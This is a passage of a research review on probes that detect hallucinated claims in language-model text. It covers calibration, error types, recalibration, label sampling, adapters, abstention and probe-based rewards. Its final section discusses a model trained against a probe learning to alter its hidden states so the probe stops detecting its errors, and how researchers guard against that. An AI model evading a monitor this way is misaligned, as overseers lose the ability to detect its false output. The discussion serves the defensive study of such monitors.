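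### Does calibration change with position or density?

None of these studies reports a probe's expected calibration error by position. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* comes closest by reporting the average confidence for each fifth of a reply. Confidence fell towards the end when models rated their own claims, but it was lowest in the middle when it was measured by agreement between repeated samples, possibly because introductions and conclusions contain general statements that appear in most samples. These averages don't show whether the scores are calibrated, since confidence should fall if accuracy falls by the same amount.

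Data from ul Islam and colleagues show roughly how large the error could be. Their models got 48.7% of the first facts wrong and 69.9% of the fifth, with an average of about 59%. Suppose a probe is calibrated for that average and the hidden states carry no information about position. The base-rate correction for each position would then turn a score of 0.50 into a 39% risk for the first fact and 61% for the fifth. In practice, hidden states are likely to carry some information about position, so a long-form probe could probably learn some of this difference.

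There is even less evidence on claim density. None of these experiments varies it while keeping length and topic fixed, so its effects on hidden states, base rates and calibration are unknown.

Density is also hard to compare across studies because it depends on how the claims are counted. Han and colleagues extracted about 58 claims from each biography of up to 512 tokens, or at least 11 per 100 tokens. Srey and colleagues set the same limit, but their counts average only 10 to 18 claims per text, assuming each domain had the same number of topics. Some of this gap probably comes from how finely the helper models split sentences. Splitting can also change the base rate of false claims. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1868" is one false claim if left whole, but one true and one false claim if split in two.

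### False alarms in a text with 20 claims

A reader would see more false alarms in a long text even if length had no effect on a probe's ranking or calibration. Suppose a reply has 20 claims, two of them false, and a probe flags 70% of false claims and 10% of true ones. These rates are about as good as those of Obeso and colleagues' best probes on LongFact entities.

On average, the probe correctly flags 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 wrong claims and falsely flags 18 × 0.1 = 1.8 correct ones. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 1.4/3.2, or 44%. On a set of single answers, half of them wrong, the same probe has a precision of 0.7/(0.7 + 0.1), or 88%.

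| | 20 single answers, 10 wrong | One text, 20 claims, 2 false | One text, 40 claims, 4 false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 7 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| False flags | 1 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Precision | 88% | 44% | 44% |
| Chance of at least one false flag | 65% | 85% | 98% |

The last row assumes that false flags occur independently. For the text with 20 claims, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. Doubling the number of claims at the same base rate doubles both the false flags and the correct ones, so precision stays at 44%. The drop in precision from 88% to 44% therefore comes entirely from the base rate, while the number of false flags also depends on the number of claims.

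If the probe's false flags tend to cluster in the same texts, perhaps because the topics are obscure, fewer texts will have a false flag, but those that do will have more, and the average stays at 1.8 per text.

A developer could raise the cut-off to get fewer false flags. Cutting the chance of any false flag in the 20-claim text to 10% would mean flagging only about 0.6% of true claims. In the two-cloud model, a probe with 70% recall at 10% false positives would find only about 24% of the errors at this higher cut-off. Precision would rise to about 80%, but the probe would miss both errors in most texts that have two.

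If longer replies contain a larger share of errors, precision rises with length. With the error rates that Zhao and colleagues measured, the same probe would have a precision of 29% on 100-word biographies and 42% on 500-word ones. AUROC would not show this difference. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on the base rate, as more informative when hallucinated tokens are rare.

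### An experiment to isolate length

One could isolate the effect of length on a probe by placing the same claim after short and long contexts. Zhao and colleagues did something similar with the section on a person's career, but the model wrote new claims each time, and they measured accuracy instead of probe scores. Lampinen and colleagues kept the questions the same, but varied the content of the context as well as its length.

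The experiment could start with 400 facts, each written in a true and a false version, such as "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" and "Marie Curie was born in Vienna". Half the claims would then be false in every condition. *LongNovel* (2026), a test of language models as hallucination detectors, also uses equal numbers of correct and hallucinated summaries at each source length from 16,000 to 100,000 tokens.

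The model would read each sentence in several contexts that differ in one respect at a time:

- To vary only the preceding tokens, put 50 or 800 tokens of accurate text on another subject in the user's prompt, and make the claim the first sentence of the reply.
- To vary only the position, keep the same 800 tokens but make them part of the reply.
- To vary only the density, compare 800 tokens of reply that contain 10 claims with 800 tokens that contain 40.

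Another condition could replace some of the accurate claims with false ones, to measure the effect of earlier errors separately from the effect of length.

The model doesn't have to write these texts itself. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* reports that feeding saved replies back into the models that wrote them produced hidden states almost identical to those from the original writing, with a cosine similarity above 0.999. The planted sentences would still differ from what a model would write on its own, so the results might not fully apply to its own errors.

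The most useful measure would be how much a probe's log-odds for the same sentence change between two contexts. If this change has a standard deviation of 1 across claims, a sample of 400 claims would give the average to within about 0.1. If the change were the same for true and false versions of a claim, length would affect only calibration, which a new intercept could fix. If the scores of the two versions moved closer together, the probe would be losing its ability to rank them.

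Running the test on both a short-answer and a long-form probe would also help explain the gap of about 0.10 AUROC on LongFact. If the short-answer probe ranked the planted claims as well after 800 tokens as after 50, the gap would probably come from the topics, the labels or the difficulty of the facts rather than text length.

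## Which kinds of error do the probes catch and miss?

The planted claims in such an experiment would all be false in the same way, since each replaces one correct name or date with a wrong one. Models also invent references, connect real people to events they had no part in, miscalculate, and misreport documents a user has supplied. A probe that catches wrong names and dates may miss these other errors.

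Errors also differ in how they arise. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston and completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with a plausible guess, "Portland". For Barack Obama, who was born in Honolulu, it may write "Chicago" because "Obama" and "Chicago" often appear together in its training data. The model may still give the right answer when the question is worded differently. *HACK* (2025) and *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) single out errors that a model makes with high certainty despite having the right knowledge.

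The table crosses the two distinctions.

| Kind of error | The model lacks the fact | The model errs confidently | In trivia training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented entity | Makes up an article on an obscure topic | Gives the same made-up article every time | Rarely |
| Real entity in a false relation | Guesses an obscure person's birthplace | Writes that Obama was born in Chicago | Yes, mostly guesses |
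| Wrong number or date | Guesses a little-known chemist's year of birth | Repeats a popular but wrong date | Yes, mostly guesses |
| Faulty reasoning | Makes up a step in place of a theorem it hasn't learned | Writes that prizes in 1903 and 1911 came six years apart | No |
| Contradiction of a supplied source | Mixes up two unfamiliar names in a letter | Gives the date from its training data, not the one in the letter | No |

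A wrong trivia answer usually names something real that doesn't fit the question, such as "Bridgeport" for the capital of Connecticut. So short-answer training covers false relations, but only where the question supplies everything except one name or number. Most wrong answers are probably guesses. This is an inference from Cheang and colleagues' data, in which 84% of Llama 3 8B's wrong answers showed no strong link to the subject of the question.

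The filter that Obeso and colleagues applied to TriviaQA also removes some errors that a model makes despite having learned the fact. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reworded questions that models had answered wrongly. They called an error a semantic illusion if any rewording, instruction or sampling setting produced the right answer, and a confabulation if none did and the model never expressed doubt. Llama answered the typical semantic-illusion question correctly on only 13% of 30 rewordings. If repeated samples behaved like rewordings, Llama would answer such a question wrongly five times in a row with probability 0.87⁵, or about 50%, so the filter would remove about half of these errors.

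### Errors with no single false word

An invented name is false wherever it appears, but a false relation can be corrected by changing different words. "Albert Einstein was born in Munich" becomes true if you change "Munich" to "Ulm" or "was born" to "grew up". No token in the sentence is false by itself, so an annotator has to choose which ones to label.

In Obeso and colleagues' data, a label often covers a whole phrase, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946". If only the date is wrong, the tokens naming the real academy are still labeled 1. The longer span "never ratified by the U.S. Senate due to opposition from Senator Henry Jackson" names a real senator and could be wrong about the vote, the reason or both. In one legal text, the pipeline marked "at his residence in San Diego", which is a made-up detail rather than a made-up name.

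Span-max makes these long labels usable because a high score at "1946" is enough to give the whole span a high score, and the hidden state there can contain information about the whole relation.

The labels therefore include some relational errors, but it isn't clear how well the probes detect them. Obeso and colleagues don't report AUROC separately for long spans, and span-max tends to give longer spans higher scores anyway. Relational errors may also be harder to detect. In a test by Gupta and Buscaldi on text from SmolLM2, a small neural network detected the first tokens of hallucinated spans with an AUROC of 0.90, but later tokens with only 0.72. A phrase that begins with "elected to" isn't false at its first word, so it may lack the stronger first-token signal.

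### Entity categories and medical text

For errors that fit in a short span, the kind of entity seems to make little difference to how well the probes work. Obeso and colleagues sorted the spans in Llama 3.1 8B's LongFact++ texts into categories such as dates, people and organisations, and measured AUROC in each category with at least 200 spans. The linear probe and the probe with LoRA adapters each performed about equally well across these categories.

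Each of these comparisons is within a single category, such as dates or people, so a probe can't score better just because some categories contain more errors than others. But the categories are based on what a span names, so the results don't separate different kinds of error within a category. For example, a false "person" could be someone who never existed or a real scientist credited with another's discovery.

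HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, tests a new subject with the same kind of label. None of it was in the training data.

| Method | HealthBench, 8B | HealthBench, 70B | MATH, 8B | MATH, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Entropy | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
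| Probe with LoRA adapters | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The linear probes score as well on HealthBench as on LongFact, whereas the uncertainty measures' scores fall by 0.06 to 0.11. So probes trained on a broad mix of long texts can transfer to a new subject.

But the score covers only errors that Claude extracted, and harmful medical advice need not contain a false entity. Obeso and colleagues describe a reply by Llama 3.3 70B about treating mania after childbirth. The reply gave too low a dose of lithium, a wrong number that a span can capture. It also called lithium generally compatible with breastfeeding, which overstates the drug's safety without naming anything false.

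Other methods that use hidden states perform less consistently across subjects. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) tested statistics that need no training. Two that measure how the hidden states of an answer's tokens relate to each other reached an AUROC of 0.92 on the most severe errors in mathematics. An attention-based statistic worked best for history and counting, but its AUROC was only 0.75 for history and 0.65 for counting.

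### What type and position give away

*HalluEntity* shows how much a detector could learn from a word's type and position in the sentence. In these biographies, 36% of numbers are hallucinated, compared with 13% of words in people's names. The rate for names is probably lower because the prompt supplied the name of the biography's subject. Position matters as much, with hallucination rates of 9% for the first six words in a sentence, 25% for the words in the middle, and 36% for the last six. If a third of all words fell in each of these three positions, a rule that used only position would have an AUROC of about 0.67.

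Simple uncertainty scores do worse than that rule. Yeh and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B over the texts and got an AUROC of 0.57 from both word probability and entropy. A language model's predictions are less certain at the start of a sentence, where many continuations are possible, and more certain near the end. The word-probability score therefore raises more false alarms at the start and misses more errors at the end, where most errors occur.

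Focus, the best of the five scores tested, reached 0.78. It scores only keywords, mostly names and other nouns, and raises a word's score if the model's attention links it to earlier uncertain words. This catches more false names, but it also flags many correct ones, such as the film title "A Bronx Tale". Another score, SAR, gives more weight to words whose removal changes the meaning of the sentence. It misses many false multi-word names because deleting one word, such as "Santa" from "Santa Cruz", hardly changes that meaning.

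Yeh and colleagues tested no probes, but a long-form probe could learn to use position as well as type.

### Does the MATH result show a general signal of correctness?

The probes in the table were trained on names, dates and citations, but they also rank solutions to mathematics problems. Obeso and colleagues suggest that the probes may have learned a broader signal of correctness, and say this needs further study.

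A simpler explanation is that the probes respond to difficulty. In this test, each of 500 solutions gets one label for its final answer and one score, the highest of any token. Suppose half of the problems are easy, with 10% of answers wrong, and half are hard, with 60% wrong. Hard problems then account for 86% of the wrong answers and 31% of the right ones. A score that only separates hard problems from easy ones would have an AUROC of

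0.5 + (0.86 − 0.31)/2 = 0.77

without locating a single mistake. Length could add to this, because harder problems tend to have longer solutions, which raises the maximum.

The semantic entropy row supports this explanation for the smaller model. Semantic entropy is computed from ten further solutions to each problem, so it doesn't depend on whether the graded solution is right. It measures only how uncertain the model is about the problem, yet its AUROC of 0.85 matches the linear probe's.

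For the 70B model, the probe is ahead by 0.07, so it may detect something about the particular solution, or it may just measure difficulty better. Sampling several solutions to the same problem and checking whether the probe scores the wrong ones higher would distinguish these explanations, but Obeso and colleagues don't report such a test. So far, the result shows that the probes can predict which problems a model will get wrong, but not that they can find the faulty step.

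The evidence on contradictions of a source is less favourable, since Obeso and colleagues' released probes ranked news summaries no better than chance.

### Invented and obscure references

References allow a better test, because indexes of published work can often show whether a reference exists. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) registered its hypotheses and analysis before querying any model. Its 900 questions cover US federal case law, academic research and medicine. A third ask about well-known works, a third about real works with only 2 to 49 citations, and a third about works that don't exist.

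Naboulsi trained a linear probe on 4,026 true and false statements drawn from two question sets. It separated true from false held-out statements with an AUROC of 0.95. It scored 0.43 on the references in answers by Tülu 3 8B, within the range of probes trained on randomly shuffled labels (0.40 to 0.63), and no higher than 0.53 at any layer. A probe trained on references and tested on references from other questions scored 0.89.

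The hidden states therefore contain a signal about invented references, but probes trained on short statements didn't detect it. Transfer failed more completely here than from TriviaQA to LongFact. This is consistent with the table of error types, since statements about science and popular myths contain few made-up articles or court cases.

Unlike the MATH test, this study checked for difficulty, which it measured by how readily the base model, before any instruction training, produced a citation for each question. On the questions about obscure or non-existent works, a probe trained to predict this measure separated real from invented references with an AUROC of 0.53, compared with 0.90 for the reference probe. The measure is crude because it rests on four answers per question. The 0.90 also pools questions about obscure works with questions about non-existent ones, so it doesn't show how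 well the probe separates real from invented references when every question concerns an obscure but real work.

The probe could be detecting familiarity, since only real articles can have appeared in the training data. Naboulsi doesn't conclude that the model represents invented references as fake, and the result comes from one 8B model with weights compressed to four bits.

### Confident errors

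If probes detect familiarity rather than truth, they should struggle with false statements that draw on familiar facts. Cheang and colleagues tested this on 12,293 short prompts like the one about Obama. For each wrong answer, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much the next-word probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error associated, because the model had relied on what it had learned about the subject. They called all other errors unassociated.

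Probes on Llama 3 8B's last-token hidden states separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but the AUROC was only 0.69 for associated errors. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 0.92 and 0.63. Word probability did no better than guessing on associated errors. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether the result is true.

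Part of this similarity between associated errors and correct answers comes from how Cheang and colleagues defined the groups. They called an error associated when the model depended on the subject more than it does in an average correct answer, so we would expect the hidden states to look alike. But they also found the resemblance in measurements that the definition didn't use, such as the size of the hidden states at the subject's name.

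Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, report better results with a different definition. They call an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 further samples all give the same answer. The table averages their AUROCs over four models and two datasets, TriviaQA and SciQ.

| Method | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Word probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
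| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset, plus a second model's hidden states | 0.83 | 0.92 |

Semantic entropy can't detect an error that never varies, but the probes still rank self-consistent errors well above chance, so activations can separate many of these errors from true recall. Changing the dataset lowers probe performance by 0.06 on self-consistent errors and by only 0.02 on the others, so transfer hurts most where detection is hardest. Adding a second model's hidden states helps because models rarely share these errors. When Qwen2.5 14B made one, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of cases.

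The two definitions cover different errors, which probably explains much of the disagreement. A model can repeat a wrong guess 16 times even if no strong association produced it. The probes also differ, since Tan and colleagues used validation data to choose the best layer, while Cheang and colleagues used the last one.

Kim and colleagues' results suggest that missing knowledge isn't always easy to detect. They re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations and found that the methods did poorly on confabulations, though the model's internal signals were more informative about them than its output. Their definition of confabulation excludes answers in which the model expresses doubt, which the detection methods flagged more readily than confident errors. Counting answers like "I'm not sure, but maybe 1946" as hallucinations could therefore make a detector look better at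 finding confident errors than it is.

All of these experiments use short answers, and Cheang and colleagues list long-form text as untested. Their data suggest that the subject of a text would matter. Among the least-known subjects, about 1% of errors were associated, compared with 29% among the best-known. If a probe is tested against the same correct items throughout, its overall AUROC is the average of its AUROCs for each kind of error, weighted by that kind's share of the errors. With the figures for Llama, this gives about 0.93 for obscure subjects and

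0.29 × 0.69 + 0.71 × 0.93 = 0.86

for famous ones. An AUROC of 0.86 looks respectable, but it would hide poor detection of the errors that readers are most likely to share.

Self-consistent errors may persist as models improve. Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the errors a probe has to find in larger models.

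### Calibration when the mix of errors changes

None of these studies measures calibration by type of error. This isn't straightforward to measure, because an item has an error type only if it is false. Every item in the group "invented entities" is a hallucination, so a calibrated probe would have to score them all 1. A usable test would group items by features that can be identified before checking whether they are true, such as whether they are dates or names, or how well known the subject is.

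A change in the mix can still spoil a pooled calibration curve, even if the base rate stays the same. Suppose a probe gives only two scores, high and low. The high score goes to 80% of errors that come from missing knowledge, 20% of confident errors and 5% of correct items. Take two sets of 1,000 items, each with 200 errors:

| | 10% of errors are confident | 50% of errors are confident |
|---|---|---|
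| Errors with the high score | 148 | 100 |
| Correct items with the high score | 40 | 40 |
| Share hallucinated at the high score | 79% | 71% |
| Errors with the low score | 52 | 100 |
| Correct items with the low score | 760 | 760 |
| Share hallucinated at the low score | 6% | 12% |

A developer who calibrates the probe on the first set would use scores of 0.79 and 0.06. Both scores are wrong on the second set, and the expected calibration error rises from 0 to about 0.055. The scores sum to about 165 expected errors instead of 200. The base-rate correction can't help, because the two sets have the same base rate.

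The more serious change is at the low score, where the risk almost doubles. A reader would leave these claims unchecked, and the overall ECE looks small because the error there is only about five percentage points. Moving from obscure to famous subjects would probably shift the mix in this direction and also lower the base rate. Correcting for the base rate alone would then lower all the scores, including the low ones that may already understate the risk of a confident error.

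## What helps when few long-form labels are available?

Machine-made labels for long texts are cheap in small numbers. 200 labelled claims cost about $1.30 at the price Han and colleagues report. Obeso and colleagues paid about $0.70 per long text annotated by Claude, so 2,000 training texts would cost roughly $1,400. Labels checked by a person are much scarcer. The remedies below range from those that need no new labels to those that need thousands of labelled texts.

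### Falling back on word probabilities

The cheapest remedy is to trust the probe less when the input is unfamiliar. Stacey and colleagues built Hybrid Back-Off on this idea. It combines a probe with the probability that the model gave to its own answer, and it measures unfamiliarity by the Mahalanobis distance:

D(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Here μ is the average hidden state in the probe's training data and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how those hidden states vary. A step counts for more in a direction where the training data vary little. The method then works as follows:

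1. Find the share R of training examples that lie closer to μ than the new example does.
2. If R is at most 0.5, give the word probability a weight of R + 0.5 and the probe the rest. If R is higher, use only the word probability.
3. Replace both scores by their ranks within the test set, scaled from 0 to 1, and take the weighted average.

Suppose an answer is farther out than a quarter of the training data, so the word probability gets a weight of 0.75 and the probe gets 0.25. If the probe ranks the answer's risk at 0.9 and the word probability ranks it at 0.4, the combined score is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.4, or about 0.53.

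This rule gives the probe very little influence. Even when the test data come from the same source as the training data, about half of the examples have an R above 0.5, so the probe gets zero weight on them. Its average weight over all examples is only one eighth.

The table gives the prediction-rejection ratio for Llama 3.1 8B, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering.

| Outputs | Method | Same dataset | Nine other datasets | Different task |
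|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Probe | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Short | Answer probability | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Short | Hybrid Back-Off | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Long | Probe | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Long | Answer probability | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Long | Hybrid Back-Off | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

On short outputs, the method avoids the probe's collapse mainly by relying on the answer probability instead. With Gemma 2 9B and training on nine other datasets, it does slightly worse than the answer probability alone (0.61 against 0.64). On long outputs, it falls back on an uninformative signal and makes a probe trained on the right dataset worse. Stacey and colleagues designed it for short answers and leave long ones to future work. Because it uses ranks, it also needs a batch of items before it can score any of them, and its scores aren't probabilities.

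The idea could work better for single entities, where word probabilities do carry information. On LongFact, perplexity and a short-answer probe both have an AUROC of about 0.75 for Llama 3.1 8B. If two equally good signals follow the two-cloud model and their errors have a correlation of ρ, their average has

AUROC = Φ(√(2/(1 + ρ)) · Φ⁻¹(0.75))

This is 0.83 if the errors are independent and 0.78 if ρ is 0.5. The real gain may be smaller, since internal variance also includes entropy, and it ranked claims in long texts no better than entropy alone.

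### Borrowing another model's labelled text

Obeso and colleagues have released their labelled texts, so a developer can train a long-form probe for a new model without labelling anything. The developer runs the new model on these texts and pairs its hidden states with the existing labels. This works because the labels describe the text, so a false date in a text generated by Llama is still false when Mistral processes it.

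A probe for Mistral Small 24B trained on text by Llama 3.1 8B came within 0.02 AUROC of one trained on Mistral's own text. This result covers only one pair of models, and both sets of texts used the same prompts and annotator, but the loss is far smaller than the 0.10 from training on trivia. For a developer with an open model and users who ask LongFact-like questions, training on another model's labeled text is probably the best place to start.

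The labels borrowed from the other model's text reflect that model's hallucination rate, but a small labelled sample of Mistral's own text would be enough to correct the probe's intercept.

A developer can also take an existing probe and the model it was trained on, and run both on the new text. This usually lowers AUROC by 0.02 to 0.04. In these tests, probes on larger models did better on every model's text, though their adapters also had more trainable weights. Running a second model takes extra computation, but it is the only one of these options that works when the hidden states of the model that wrote the text are not public.

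Short-answer probes can sometimes use signals from a model other than the one that generated the claims without performing worse. When Srey and colleagues had Qwen3-4B read claims by Gemma 3 12B, the combined probe averaged 0.63 outside the first set of biographies, compared with 0.61 using Gemma's own signals.

### Mixing short answers with long texts

Obeso and colleagues report that training on both short answers and long texts gave the best overall performance, and that training on long texts alone also worked well. They give no figures for the difference. Their mixture was mostly long texts, whereas a developer with few long-form labels would have mostly short answers.

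Suppose a developer has 7,000 short answers and 256 labelled long-form claims. In a plain mixture, the claims make up 3.5% of the examples and barely affect the probe. Giving each claim a weight of 27 would balance the two groups, but then one mislabelled claim would count as much as 27 mislabelled short answers.

Another approach is to start from the short-answer weights w₀ and let the long-form labels pull the probe away from them:

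L = L_long + λ‖w − w₀‖²

L_long is the logistic loss on the long-form claims. A very large λ leaves the short-answer probe almost unchanged, and when λ = 0 the short-answer probe has no effect. Srey and colleagues describe adapting a short-answer probe with a few target labels as the natural next step, but they did not test it.

### Recalibrating on a small sample

Recalibration keeps the probe fixed and changes only how its scores are converted into probabilities. It needs fewer labels than training the probe because there is much less to fit.

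Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and c, to labelled examples:

q = σ(a + c · ln(p/(1 − p)))

Here p is the original score and q is the new one. The same equation described the faults on a reliability diagram. A developer fits a and c with the logistic loss, which is also used to train the probe. With very few labels, they can fix c at 1 and fit only a, which corrects the base rate.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the risk of error never falls as the score rises. It sorts the claims by score and merges two neighbouring groups whenever the group with the higher score has the lower share of errors. The merged group is given the combined share of errors, and the merging repeats until no such pair is left.

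Suppose a developer labels 200 claims from long texts and finds that 38 are false:

| Original score | Claims | False | Share false | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 40 | 6 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.125 |
| 0.7 | 40 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 16 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

Platt scaling gives a = −1.65 and c = 0.55, so the original scores were too high and too extreme. Isotonic regression merges the groups at 0.3 and 0.5, because their observed rates of 15% and 10% are in the wrong order, and assigns both groups a probability of 10/80 = 0.125.

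The expected calibration error on these claims falls from 0.31 to 0.03 with Platt scaling and to 0.01 with isotonic regression. But isotonic regression also fits chance patterns in the sample more closely, so its lower error doesn't make it the better choice. If the three highest-scoring claims in a sample all happened to be false, isotonic regression would give every later claim in that range a probability of 1 of being false. Platt scaling is usually safer with a few hundred labels. With thousands, isotonic regression becomes more attractive because the real curve may not have the shape that Platt scaling assumes.

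Since recalibration doesn't improve the ranking, a claim with an original score of 0.9 still has a 60% chance of being true.

### Sampling texts instead of claims

The 200 claims in the example carry less information than 200 unrelated claims would. Claims in one text share a subject, and a model that gets one fact about an obscure chemist wrong will tend to get others wrong too. One false claim can also cause another, as with Vienna in the Curie biography.

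The usual measure of this loss is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of labelled claims per text, and ρ is the correlation between the labels of two claims from the same text. Dividing the number of claims by the design effect gives the number of independent claims that would estimate the error rate equally well. The table uses ρ = 0.1. If a model got 60% of facts right on half of the topics and 20% on the other half, ρ would be 0.17.

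| How the 200 claims are spread | Design effect | Equivalent independent claims | Standard error of a 19% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 texts, 1 claim each | 1.0 | 200 | 2.8 points |
| 20 texts, 10 claims each | 1.9 | 105 | 3.8 points |
| 4 texts, 50 claims each | 5.9 | 34 | 6.7 points |

A developer who pays per claim should draw many texts at random and label a few random claims from each, rather than label every claim in, say, four biographies.

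The same dependence can inflate test scores, and may have done so on Han and colleagues' validation claims. The developer should therefore hold out whole texts and keep texts about the same subject together. With 20 texts, one can fit the curve on 16, test it on the other four, and rotate until every text has been used for testing once. Error bars should also come from resampling whole texts, since resampling individual claims would make them too narrow.

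### Training on a few hundred claims

The 128 to 256 labelled examples that are enough on short-answer benchmarks may be too few for long texts. When Srey and colleagues trained probes for Qwen3-8B on biography claims, the probes were still improving at 256 claims, and most of the benefit disappeared on other subjects.

A more flexible classifier didn't transfer better to other subjects. When trained on 128 biography claims, a small neural network scored 0.74 on biographies, slightly above the linear probe's 0.72, but averaged 0.57 on the other subjects, below the linear probe's 0.61. With so few labels, it seems better to keep the probe linear and spread the labels over the subjects that users ask about, although none of these studies compared a narrow sample with a broad one of the same size.

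### Training adapters with the probe

A linear probe can only find a direction that already exists in the hidden states. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) change the hidden states to make errors easier to detect. They leave the model's original weight matrices fixed and add the product of two thin matrices to each one they adapt. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter trains about 131,000 values, or 0.8% as many as the matrix contains.

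To limit the side effects on the model's writing, Obeso and colleagues add a penalty to the probe's loss:

L = (1 − λ)L_probe + λL_reg

They tried two penalties, the ordinary loss for predicting the next word and the KL divergence, which measures how far the adapted model's word probabilities have moved from the original's. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the adapted model's answers to the original's, and MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

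| Version | AUROC on LongFact | KL divergence | Win rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, no adapters | 0.854 | 0 | 50% | 70.9% |
| Adapters, no penalty | 0.894 | 0.105 | 36% | 63.4% |
| Adapters, next-word penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.894 | 0.050 | 34% | 67.4% |
| Adapters, KL penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.890 | 0.005 | 53% | 71.2% |

The KL penalty also prevents the drop in MMLU. Obeso and colleagues' main results come from the version in the third row, which gives worse answers than the original model, so the KL penalty is a better choice for developers.

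Some of the changes in behaviour may be welcome. With a light next-word penalty and the probe at the last layer, Llama 3.3 70B still named the wrong referee in one answer, but added that it could not confirm the name. The researchers describe such examples as anecdotal.

With only 2,000 labelled texts for each of three models, adapters raised AUROC by 0.04 to 0.06 over a linear probe. This gain was at least as large as on the Llama models, whose probes had about 25,000 examples. Training on the full set took less than two hours on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor. Whether adapters still help with 50 or 100 labelled texts is unknown.

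### Declining to answer

The SimpleQA experiment shows how a probe of this quality performs in use. Obeso and colleagues tested five models, and each model abstained once a token scored above 0.5. The first two columns of results are theirs, and the last two are calculated from those.

| Model | Correct among attempted | Questions attempted | Right answers lost | Wrong answers prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
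| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.9% → 50.4% | 76.1% → 19.1% | 55% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7% → 48.8% | 10.1% → 2.2% | 46% | 86% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 18.6% → 37.6% | 29.5% → 7.6% | 48% | 80% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.1% → 23.2% | 59.8% → 9.2% | 61% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.5% → 11.3% | 79.4% → 11.2% | 71% | 87% |

Declining to answer at random would have left the accuracy in the first column unchanged, so the probes help. But every model also loses roughly half or more of its right answers, which the researchers consider impractical for real use.

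It is also much worse than the TriviaQA results suggest. On TriviaQA, a probe with adapters on the same model caught 95% of wrong answers while flagging 10% of right ones. SimpleQA has harder questions and no filter to remove the borderline ones, which probably explains much of the gap.

Stopping at the first flag would be even less practical in long texts, because most would contain at least one correct claim flagged by mistake. A system for long texts has to handle each flagged claim separately.

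### Using probe scores as rewards

Prasad and colleagues built such a system for Gemma 3 12B. When their probes flag an entity, the model is prompted separately to write a short passage that keeps, retracts or corrects the claim. Two further probes score the retractions and corrections. Reinforcement learning then uses these scores as rewards, making high-scoring outputs more likely.

In use, the system samples 32 responses to each flagged entity. It picks the most common of the three actions, then the response with the highest probe score for that action, and inserts it into the text. The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. For every 100 hallucinations by the original model:

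- The trained model writes 10 fewer even without any interventions.
- Inserting corrections and retractions into the text prevents another 35, because the model writes more carefully after them.
- The interventions resolve a further 13 directly, which leaves 42.

Training on probe scores accounts for only part of this reduction. The original model, with the same monitoring and inserted interventions but no reinforcement learning, achieved a reduction comparable to the 31% that the trained model reached without inserting its corrections. A small part of the 35% reduction may also come from writing less, since texts with insertions averaged 59 checkable entities instead of 64.

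Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps with probes cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search. But the team had first used Gemini to label about five million entities, so this approach still needs a large set of labels, though it gets more use out of them.

A model optimised against a probe could also learn to earn a better score by changing its hidden states so that the probe no longer detects its errors, rather than by correcting its facts. The probe would then be useless for monitoring as well. Prasad and colleagues guard against this by calculating the rewards from the hidden states of the original model, which training doesn't change. The reward probes selected equally good interventions whether they used the original or the trained model's hidden states, which suggests that the trained model had not learned to evade them. Prasad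 and colleagues warn that further optimisation might change this.

Freezing the original model doesn't stop the trained one from learning to write false text that the probe scores as true. Gemini both supplied the training labels and judged the final results, so the 58% figure would not reveal mistakes the probes learned from its labels.

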